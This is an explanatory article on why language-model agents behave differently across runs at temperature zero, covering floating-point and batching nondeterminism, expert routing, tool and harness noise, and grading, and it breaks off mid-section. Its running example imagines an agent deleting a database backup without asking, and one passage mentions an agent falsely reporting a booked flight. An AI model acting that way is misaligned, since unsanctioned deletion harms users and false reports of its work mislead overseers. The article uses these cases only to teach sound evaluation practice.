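# Why AI agents act differently from run to run at temperature zero, and how many runs a comparison needs

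## Trajectories, temperature zero and what a comparison claims

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model's output trigger actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Developers and safety researchers often compare two versions of an agent, for example to find out whether a new instruction makes it more careful. This is hard because the same agent often takes different steps when it repeats a task, even at temperature zero, a setting that removes the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words.

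### The agent loop

The language model in an agent receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, stored as whole numbers) and computes a score for every token that could come next. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, usually called the harness, though some papers call it the scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most tool-calling agents follow much the same cycle.

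First the harness builds a context, the full text that the model will receive. In Codex this begins with a system message, tool definitions and general instructions. The harness then adds a passage on file permissions and network access, with instructions on when to ask the user before running a shell command, followed by a note on the working directory and finally the user's request. The model generates tokens one at a time, and each new token is added to the context before the model computes the next. The finished string is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README file. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the request and the result to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user, which can be a question, and no further tool call. The agent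 may also have created, changed or removed files by then, and those changes are part of its output.

Codex resends the whole history on every pass. The model itself keeps no memory between passes, so step 3 can affect step 30 only through the context or through changes the tools make to files and services.

A run is one complete attempt by one agent configuration at one task, and its trajectory is the full ordered record: model text, tool calls and tool results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trajectory of a run with K steps as

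τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where C₁ is the opening context, G is what the model generates at a step, R is what the environment returns, and ⊕ means "followed by". They count the tool results as part of the trajectory because those tokens shape the model's later output just as its own tokens do. The formula fits harnesses that only ever append. Codex replaces a very long history with a shorter substitute, and from that point on the model no longer sees the trajectory as it happened.

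The agent configuration is everything a researcher deliberately holds fixed across runs: the model, prompt, tools, harness and settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls a run a "trial", notes that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the model and the harness together. It is easy to leave some settings unspecified, and their defaults can differ between models. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons, runs at medium, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran at high. A researcher who switches from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 by changing only the model name in such a request therefore also changes the effort level.

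### What temperature does

At each position the model supplies one score per token, and the software has to turn those scores into a choice. It first converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, and the exponential turns wider gaps into more uneven probabilities. Suppose the only plausible tokens are "ask" with a score of 3.0, "delete" with 2.8 and "list" with 1.0.

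| Temperature | "ask" (3.0) | "delete" (2.8) | "list" (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 39.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | about 0% |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0% |

The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, here 0.2. The odds of the top token against the runner-up are exp(margin / T) to 1, or about 1.2 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.02. As T approaches zero, the odds grow without limit for any margin above zero. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and the documentation for LangChain, a library for building agents, describes a temperature of zero as equivalent to it. If the top tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule can choose between them.

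Runs at temperature zero should repeat exactly if the model always computes the same scores for the same context and every tool always returns the same result for the same call. Two runs start from the same context, so the top token is the same in both. Adding that token to both contexts keeps them identical, so the next token is also the same, and so on to the end of the first tool call. The harness then executes identical calls and gets identical results. The second step therefore starts from identical contexts too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

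The reasoning is valid, but its two assumptions are open to doubt. Anthropic warns in its API reference that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0.

A request for temperature zero does not always take effect. Agno, another agent library, used to drop an explicit zero for Claude models without notice because its code treated 0.0 as unset, so the request ran at the default of about 1. Some newer models do not let users set the temperature at all. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude 4.7 Opus no longer supports temperature and ignores any value sent. A user's post in OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only the value 1, and the vendor EvoLink lists temperature among the parameters that GPT-6 Astra rejects. Outside researchers cannot request greedy decoding from such models,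 so random sampling adds to whatever else varies between runs. Readers of a write-up that reports temperature zero have reason to check that the setting took effect.

### Same text, same actions, same verdict

People who say that an agent "did the same thing twice" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally demanding.

In the strictest sense, two runs are the same only if their trajectories match token for token, so a single changed comma makes them different. The natural measurement is the first divergence, the earliest token or step at which two runs of the same configuration on the same task differ. Bjarnason and colleagues define it for tokens as the smallest position k at which the two trajectories' k-th tokens differ.

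A looser standard requires only that the agent take the same actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compares the sequence of tool names separately from the arguments passed with each call. For the sequence, he counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run lists a folder, reads a file and deletes it, while another lists the folder and deletes the file unread, one edit separates them and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For the arguments, he divides the number of settings that two calls share by the number of distinct settings across both. Two delete commands that name the same file but differ in whether they force the deletion share one setting out of three. His tools were simulations that always gave the same output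 for the same input, so any difference had to start with the model. Although his measures can also be used at temperature zero, his figures do not apply there because he ran the models at a temperature of 1.0.

The loosest standard concerns the verdict, which records whether a run passed or failed, or whether a named behaviour occurred. The verdict comes from a grader, which may be a test script, another language model or a person. Two runs can share a verdict and have little else in common. This is partly why AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reads transcripts as well as pass rates. A run may fail because a bug got in the agent's way, and a pass rate alone would not distinguish it from a run in which the agent could not do the task.

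Identical text implies identical actions, and identical actions lead to the same verdict if the environment and the grader respond the same way. But runs can also reach the same verdict through different actions, or take the same actions with different text. For example, two runs may delete the same file after announcing it in different words, and for most purposes that difference doesn't matter.

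A verdict also depends on what the grader inspects. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. An agent may say in the transcript that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For questions about an agent's conduct, the outcome often omits the relevant evidence. If an agent deletes a file, the disk ends up the same whether the agent asked and received permission or never asked. A grader that inspects only the final disk would give both runs the same verdict, so checking whether the agent asked requires grading the transcript.

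### Two runs and a deleted file

Suppose a researcher compares two configurations, A and B, at temperature zero with the same model, harness and tools. Their system prompts differ only in one line, which is "Work efficiently" in A and "Work carefully" in B. The task is to clean up a project folder that contains an old database backup. The researcher runs each configuration once, and A deletes the backup without asking, while B asks the user first. One run of each is not enough to show that the word "carefully" makes the agent ask before it deletes, because either configuration might act differently if run again.

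If runs at temperature zero repeated exactly, part of that report would be reliable. A would delete the backup every time, B would ask every time, and one run of each would be enough to show how they act on this task. People presumably run an agent only once at temperature zero largely because they assume its runs repeat in this way.

Exact repetition would be less useful than it seems, though. Runs would repeat only if every detail stayed the same, including details unrelated to whether an agent is careful, such as the order in which the harness lists the tools or the seed a program uses to arrange its data. These details make up the content-free state of a run, which is everything the claim under test does not mention. A claim about the word "carefully" should still hold when the tools are listed in a different order. If A asks first under one tool order and deletes under another, the result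 of a pair of runs would depend on that order, even if both runs were perfectly repeatable.

The behaviour rate is the probability that a configuration shows a named behaviour on a given task. We estimate it by repeating the run and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If A deletes the backup without asking in 12 of 20 runs, the estimate is 60%. The rate depends on both the configuration and the task, so the same configuration may have a rate near zero on a different folder.

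Benchmarks use a similar number called pass@1, which is the probability that a configuration solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most researchers run each task once and report the fraction solved, which is often only a rough estimate of pass@1. Configurations with the same pass@1 can also differ in how consistent they are. One that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does one that solves every task half of the time. The first would get the same score on every repetition, while the second would solve a different set of tasks each time.

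With rates in hand, the researcher's sentence about A and B comes apart into three separate claims.

One claim is that the behaviour can occur, meaning that A's rate of deleting without asking on this task is above zero. A single run is enough to show this if the transcript is accurate and the configuration was what the researcher thought it was. Sometimes that is all anyone needs, as when a developer who thought the agent would never delete a backup unasked learns that it can and has something to fix. B's run likewise proves that B can ask, but not that B never deletes, since a behaviour with a rate of 30% will be absent from most single runs. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between the questions "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" One run can be enough to answer yes to the first, but not to the second.

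A stronger claim is that A and B have different behaviour rates on this task. One run of each is weak evidence for this, because a researcher could see the same pair of results even if both configurations deleted the backup in 60% of runs. It helps to know the noise floor, which is the size of difference that turns up when a configuration is compared with itself. Suppose the researcher runs A twenty times and splits the runs into two groups of ten, and A deletes the backup six times in one group and four times in the other. The groups differ by 20 percentage points even though the configuration is the same. One split gives only one gap, but repeated splits would show how widely the gaps range. A gap of similar size between ten runs of A and ten of B would then not be a reason to think that the word "carefully" had an effect.

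People usually want to make a still broader claim, that A and B differ on tasks of this kind. This claim is about the average difference between the rates over a whole population of tasks, and it can be false when the claim about the single folder is true, or the reverse. Suppose that B's line lowers the rate of deletion without asking by 40 percentage points on folders with backups and raises it by 40 on folders with temporary files. If the two sorts of folder are equally common, the average difference is zero, although A and B differ on every task. Or the line may change the rate on most folders but not on this one, because here both configurations always ask.

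Repeating the original task a thousand times would give precise estimates of the two rates for that folder but almost no information about any other. The researcher also has to decide what "this kind" covers. The backup task belongs to several populations: tasks that clean up folders, tasks that delete files, and tasks with steps the agent cannot undo. The line in the prompt might affect behavior in one of these populations and not in the others. To test the broad claim, the researcher therefore starts by choosing the population and drawing a number of tasks from it, before anyone has seen how A and B behave on them.

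## Why the model's arithmetic differs between identical requests

On most servers, the scores a model computes for the same context shift slightly with the number of other requests the server is processing at the time. Occasionally the shift is large enough to change the top token. The argument that runs at temperature zero should repeat exactly assumed that these scores never change.

### From rounding to a changed token

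Computers store a model's scores, and every intermediate result, as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. They round the result of each addition to fit, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

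Developers commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a BF16 total, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, and any result less than halfway there rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1, because each result rounds back to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, gives the same total in either order here, though order affects other FP32 sums.

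The model computes every score from a very large number of sums, many with thousands of terms. GPUs, the chips that usually run these models, have many cores that work at the same time. A small program called a kernel carries out each operation and divides the work among the cores. Each core can take whole sums when there are many of them. With only a few sums, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel cuts each sum into pieces, has different cores add up the pieces, and then combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, much as adding the two fours first did.

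The number of sums depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to use the hardware efficiently. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave it as they finish, so its size varies with traffic. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can land in batches of different sizes, so the server may add their numbers in different orders and produce slightly different scores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this explanation. The number of other requests in the batch can affect the result, but their content does not. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on which or how many other requests share the batch, and many standard kernels lack this property.

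A small shift in the scores usually has no effect, because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose rounding can move any score by at most ε. In the worst case, the top score falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, which narrows the margin between them by 2ε. The top token can therefore change only if the margin is no larger than 2ε. In the earlier example, "ask" scored 3.0 and "delete" scored 2.8, so the agent could go from asking to deleting if "ask" fell and "delete" rose by a little over 0.1 each.

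Yuan and colleagues recorded a real case of this kind. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The difference between the two words' scores, calculated from these probabilities, had changed by about 0.125.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how far margins move in general. They ran fixed passages through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the two highest scores at each of 32,640 positions. FP16 in the table is another 16-bit format, with three more bits of precision than BF16.

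| Format | Shift in the margin that 99.9% of positions stayed within | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.00006 | 0 |

The shift in BF16 is exactly eight times the shift in FP16. We should expect this if rounding is the cause, because FP16 has three more bits of precision and 2³ = 8. For this model, the larger shifts in BF16 could close a margin of 0.2, but the usual shifts in FP16 would be far too small. The flips also happened at small margins, as the margin condition predicts. In another FP16 test, all 62 flips were at positions with a margin below 0.05, which made up only 4.3% of all positions.

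*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports similar rates in five models with up to 14 billion parameters answering maths and coding problems. Batching changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps up to the first divergence between the two outputs. In the four ordinary Llama and Qwen models, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the alternatives ranked below fiftieth place, which near ties do not easily explain.

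Longer outputs seem to diverge more often mainly because they contain more near ties. Chu and colleagues compared the values a model stores for each token with those from a reference run, and found that the discrepancy stayed flat until the first changed token, where it jumped at least twelvefold. This suggests that the process differs from the one Yuan and colleagues describe, in which rounding errors build up over a long output until one of them changes a token.

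### The sums in RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention

Most operations in a model process each number separately, so the batch cannot affect them. Thinking Machines names three operations that instead add many numbers together.

For each token, RMSNorm takes a list of numbers, averages their squares and divides each number by the square root of that average, which keeps the values in a steady range. The usual kernel gives each list to one core. With a larger batch, each core works through more lists, one after another, but the order of addition within each list stays the same. If a batch has fewer lists than there are cores, a fast kernel may split each sum of squares across several cores, which changes that order.

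In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is a sum of products. The kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, a method called split-K. The kernel may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, and these may add in a different order internally. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows should not affect it.

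Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so its sums run over the whole context. Servers cache intermediate values for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a kernel handles a 128-token context in blocks of 32. If all the tokens are new, they fill four blocks. If 80 are already cached and 48 are new, a kernel that treats the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, so it combines five partial sums instead of four.

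A second complication arises during generation, when each request adds only one token at a time. This leaves little work to divide among the cores, so the kernel splits the context, for instance 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The number of pieces depends on how many cores would otherwise be idle, which depends on the batch. The batch-invariant solution fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary with the context's length. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

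The cache matters for agents because the harness sends the whole history back at every step. Sometimes the server still has most of that history in its cache, and sometimes it has to compute it again. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared the same prompts with this kind of caching on and off. The generated text changed for 30% to 52% of the prompts, depending on the model. Replacing one attention kernel with another changed the text for 39% to 55%. These figures come from one author's self-published book and deserve some caution. They also come from deliberately changing a setting, so they don't measure how often an ordinary server would produce a different text.

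*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists which standard kernels are batch-invariant. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication is not, and neither is the default RMSNorm in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models. The attention kernel FlashAttention-3 is batch-invariant if it does not split the context. When a model runs on several GPUs, adding up their partial results is another source of differences, and the ring-based method, which is common, is not batch-invariant either.

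### Random threads or changing batches

A single request repeated on an otherwise idle machine gives the same result each time. The result would vary if, as is widely believed, GPU cores finished their work in an unpredictable order and each added its part to a running total as it finished, making the order of addition random.

GPUs have an operation that works like this, called an atomic add. Thinking Machines argues that it plays no role in the forward pass, the computation that takes a model from context to scores. There are usually enough separate sums to keep the cores busy without splitting any of them, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Gond and colleagues also report that the kernels in the forward pass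 do not use atomic adds.

As a control, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each sequence alone twice before running it in a batch, and the top tokens never differed between the two solo runs. But Verma found that repeated runs with the same attention kernel differed on 0.86% of prompts. Verma did not trace the cause, and the server may have grouped the 256 prompts differently each time.

If the batch causes the variation, batch-invariant kernels should eliminate it. Thinking Machines tested this by requesting 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. Ordinary kernels produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 completions. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace,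 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The test used one prompt and one model, so we can't use it to predict how many distinct completions other prompts or models would produce. It is much better evidence about the cause, because replacing the kernels removed every difference. That would be hard to explain if threads were reordering the sums at random.

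The forward pass therefore gives the same result each time it runs on an identical batch, but it still varies for users because they can't control what other people send to the server.

### What changes across machines and formats

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of maths problems, and the two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

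| Problems and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

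The deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. FP32 made accuracy nearly constant in every case. FP16 usually reduced the variation, but on AIME'24 the DeepSeek model based on Llama varied more in FP16 than in BF16.

The text of the answers varied far more than the scores. In BF16, over 90% of the MATH500 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed between at least two of the 12 setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, the length of that model's answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32.

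These results are most informative about evaluations repeated on different machines. A rerun on the same server would change fewer things and might vary less. The paper also attributes its findings to random thread timing, but its experiments do not test that explanation. Every comparison changes the hardware or the batch size, and either change can alter the order of addition even if thread timing is not random.

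Testing a server at only one sequence length can easily miss this kind of variation. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied sequence length, about 54% of the margins shifted at 256 tokens. At 512 tokens, none shifted at any of the three batch sizes they tried. At 384 tokens, margins shifted in batches of 8 and 16 but not in a batch of 32. The kernels happened to use the same order of addition for some shapes and not for others.

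### Mixture-of-experts models

The model in the Feynman test, like many recent large models, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can swap them. The layer then computes with different weights, so a tiny change in its input can cause a much larger change in its output. This swap cannot happen in a dense model because it has no router.

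The best measurements come from research on reinforcement learning, where developers often generate text with one program and train the model with another. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) passed the same text through SGLang and a training program called Megatron. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the routers' choices differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model. When the researchers made Megatron reuse the experts that SGLang had chosen, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so most of the extra discrepancy relative to the dense model came from routing.

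*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a smaller mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. Score shifts in the mixture-of-experts model had a standard deviation of 0.336, about four times the dense model's 0.079. The two programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of positions. Even at those positions, the standard deviation was 0.240, so routing at the current token cannot account for the whole difference. The effects of different expert choices at earlier tokens may carry over to the current one. This would fit the result from Ma and colleagues, who matched the experts for the whole sequence and saw most of the extra gap disappear.

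Two programs differ in more ways than two batches on one server, so these figures probably overstate the effect of batching. There is little direct evidence on batches. Verma ran one prompt in five different batches and repeated this five times. Two dense models produced one and two distinct completions, while two mixture-of-experts models produced two and an average of 3.8. The models also differed in size and family, and Verma did not record which experts they used. The flip rates from Chu and colleagues are all for dense models, so they don't show how much higher the rate is for models with a router.

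### Cures and their cost

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so they can't use some of the methods that make ordinary kernels fast. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with outputs of about 100 tokens each. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM.

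vLLM and SGLang have since added optional batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second across eight workloads. The loss can be worse when only some requests need repeatable output, because the mode applies to the whole batch. The server generated 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the eleven required determinism. They tested version 0.5.3rc0 and were presenting a competing method. But *IsoMoE* (2026), a later paper on running mixture-of-experts models across CPUs and GPUs, still cites a loss of up to 52% for Llama-3 models in this mode.

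The competing method, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Every so often, it recomputes a window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, so the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If not, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and generates the rest again. With the eleven requests, the server generated 911 tokens per second. When every request needed checking, it regenerated at most 11% of tokens.

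Chu and colleagues' system, MarginGate, reduces the checking further by recomputing a step only if the margin is below a chosen threshold. In their tests, this reproduced the reference output exactly while checking 18.6% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. The reasoning model needed checks at 49.5% of steps. The guarantee is weaker than that of batch-invariant kernels because the threshold is the smallest one that worked on a set of test problems. A larger shift than any in that set could still go undetected.

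Higher precision makes rounding differences much smaller but doesn't remove them, so identical requests can still produce different tokens when the top candidates are exactly or very nearly tied. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged when using it.

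One could also change the model so that it has fewer near ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training loss L_CE:

L = L_CE + λ · max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores, m is the target margin, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when the margin is above m. Following the margin condition, m is set to twice the shift that 99.9% of positions stay within. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths problems, the penalty reduced flips from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

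The improvement did not carry over to programming problems, and the experiments trained only models with about half a billion parameters or fewer. More importantly, the largest margin at which a flip occurred did not shrink. The training made near ties rarer, but the hardware still produced shifts of the same size. The training can therefore make variation less frequent, but it can't guarantee that two runs will match.

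### What users of hosted models control

Users who call a hosted model through an API do not normally choose the batch size, kernels, number format or hardware. These services usually offer at most a temperature and a seed. Several newer models reject or ignore the temperature setting, and Anthropic warns that results may vary even at a temperature of zero.

A seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to draw a token. At temperature zero the software doesn't draw tokens at random, so a seed has no effect. At higher temperatures a seed can make outputs repeat, but only if the scores repeat too. On a server without batch-invariant kernels, the probabilities differ slightly each time, so the same random number will occasionally select a different token. SGLang's deterministic mode makes both the scores and the random numbers repeat, as Gond and colleagues describe, so the same input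 and seed always give the same sample. People who run their own models can therefore get repeatable output at any temperature.

OpenAI added a seed parameter to its API in November 2023 but promised only a best effort at repeatable output. Responses also carried a system fingerprint, which identified the backend configuration that produced them. If two responses have different fingerprints, the provider has changed that configuration, and a comparison between them may reflect the change. Even when the fingerprints match, the model may have added numbers in a different order for each response, because the batch size can vary between requests within a single configuration.

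Researchers who need exact repetition can get it most dependably by running an open-weight model themselves with batch-invariant kernels and keeping the hardware and software fixed. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or a new version of PyTorch, the library many of these systems are built on, can change the results even when the batch stays the same.

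## What else changes between runs: tools, harness, servers and graders

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same scores only when the context is the same. Much of an agent's context comes from the harness and tools, and the output of either can differ between runs. A grader can also grade the same trajectory differently from one run to the next.

### Clocks and live data

In the backup example, the agent might list the files in the project folder along with the time each one last changed. If the harness creates a new copy of the folder for every run, those times differ, so different tokens enter the context. Request identifiers and temporary file names can have the same effect.

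In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on the same 16 tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed and freshly started tool servers. The agent called its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The researchers could check 1,388 tool calls in the first run, 1,372 in the second and 1,343 in the third. They attribute the differences to timestamps in the tool results and to a harness that retried calls differently each time. The model server's output wasn't repeatable either, so the counts don't show how much the tools contributed.

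The same call to a tool that draws on live data can return results that differ by far more than a timestamp. For *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) resent the calls from 246 recorded trajectories to the live servers, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% had the same effect as before, and almost all the others succeeded but returned something different. Calls to developer tools matched the record 90% of the time, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources.

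Chen and colleagues found less change. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 tools changed their responses although their version numbers stayed the same. But the researchers removed timestamps and request identifiers before comparing responses, and several of their servers work on local files or databases, which change only when someone changes them. One file tool still returned a different list of folders because of a rename on the researchers' own machine, but they did not count it among the seven.

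Tool descriptions are also part of the context, and a version number may not be enough to recover them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. Researchers therefore need to save their own copy of the definitions, along with every tool result. For local tasks, they can also start each run from the same copy of the files and set the clock to a fixed time.

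### Time and memory limits

A command that takes 58 seconds on a quiet machine may take 62 on a busy one. If the harness stops commands after 60 seconds, the agent receives the output in one run and an error message in the other, and may well act differently next. A retry can add another message to the context if the harness shows the model the failed attempt. A time limit on the whole run can change the verdict directly, because the grader scores only what the agent finished in time. Logging each command's duration, each retry and the reason a run ended makes these cases easy to find.

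Memory limits can also stop a command or a whole run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures their effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment for which the system reserves resources. The system kills the container if it exceeds a hard limit. Anthropic had set both the reservation and the limit to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. It then tried six configurations, from this strict setting to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

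Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict setting to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, since most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised success by almost 4 points, although errors fell by only 1.6. Agents could now install large libraries and run memory-heavy tests. The total gain over the strict setting was 6 points, and a gain that large would occur less than 1% of the time if the limits had no effect.

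One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others code the mathematics themselves and finish. A memory limit can therefore distort a comparison even when both configurations face the same one. If "Work carefully" makes the agent run more tests, B will hit the limit more often than A.

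The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model's API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. It recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the hard limit separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes. It is sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched.

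### Simulated users and shortened histories

Some tasks need a user who answers questions, and benchmarks often have another language model play the user. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 258 tasks with images and tools, uses GPT-5.4 for this role. Each reply enters the agent's context, so a reworded reply can change what the agent does next, just as a changed tool result can.

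A simulated user can also make mistakes, such as leaving out a detail that the agent needs. The benchmark uses another model to check for this. Excluding conversations that failed the check removed 30 to 72 of the 258 tasks, depending on the agent, and raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 at its high thinking setting from 41.5% to 45.8%. The paper reports that the ranking of agents stayed the same, though two Qwen models 0.4 points apart swapped places. The check is unreliable. A human reviewer found 10 bad conversations in a sample of 100. The checking model caught only 4 of them and also rejected 17 of the 90 good ones. Replacing the simulated user with a fixed script would remove the variation, but a script can't answer questions that its writer did not expect.

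Long runs can also differ if the harness shortens the history, as Codex does. Harnesses commonly do this when the history passes a set length, so a few extra lines of tool output can trigger it a step earlier. If a model writes the shorter version, its wording can vary too, and one run might keep the user's remark that the backups matter while another drops it. Researchers can check for this by saving the history before and after each replacement. On short tasks, they may be able to set the limit high enough that the harness never shortens the history.

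### The order of the tool list

Even the order in which the harness lists the tools can change the outcome. Many harnesses are written in Python. If a harness stores its tools in a Python collection called a set, their order depends on a number called the hash seed. Python picks a new seed each time the program starts, unless someone fixes it.

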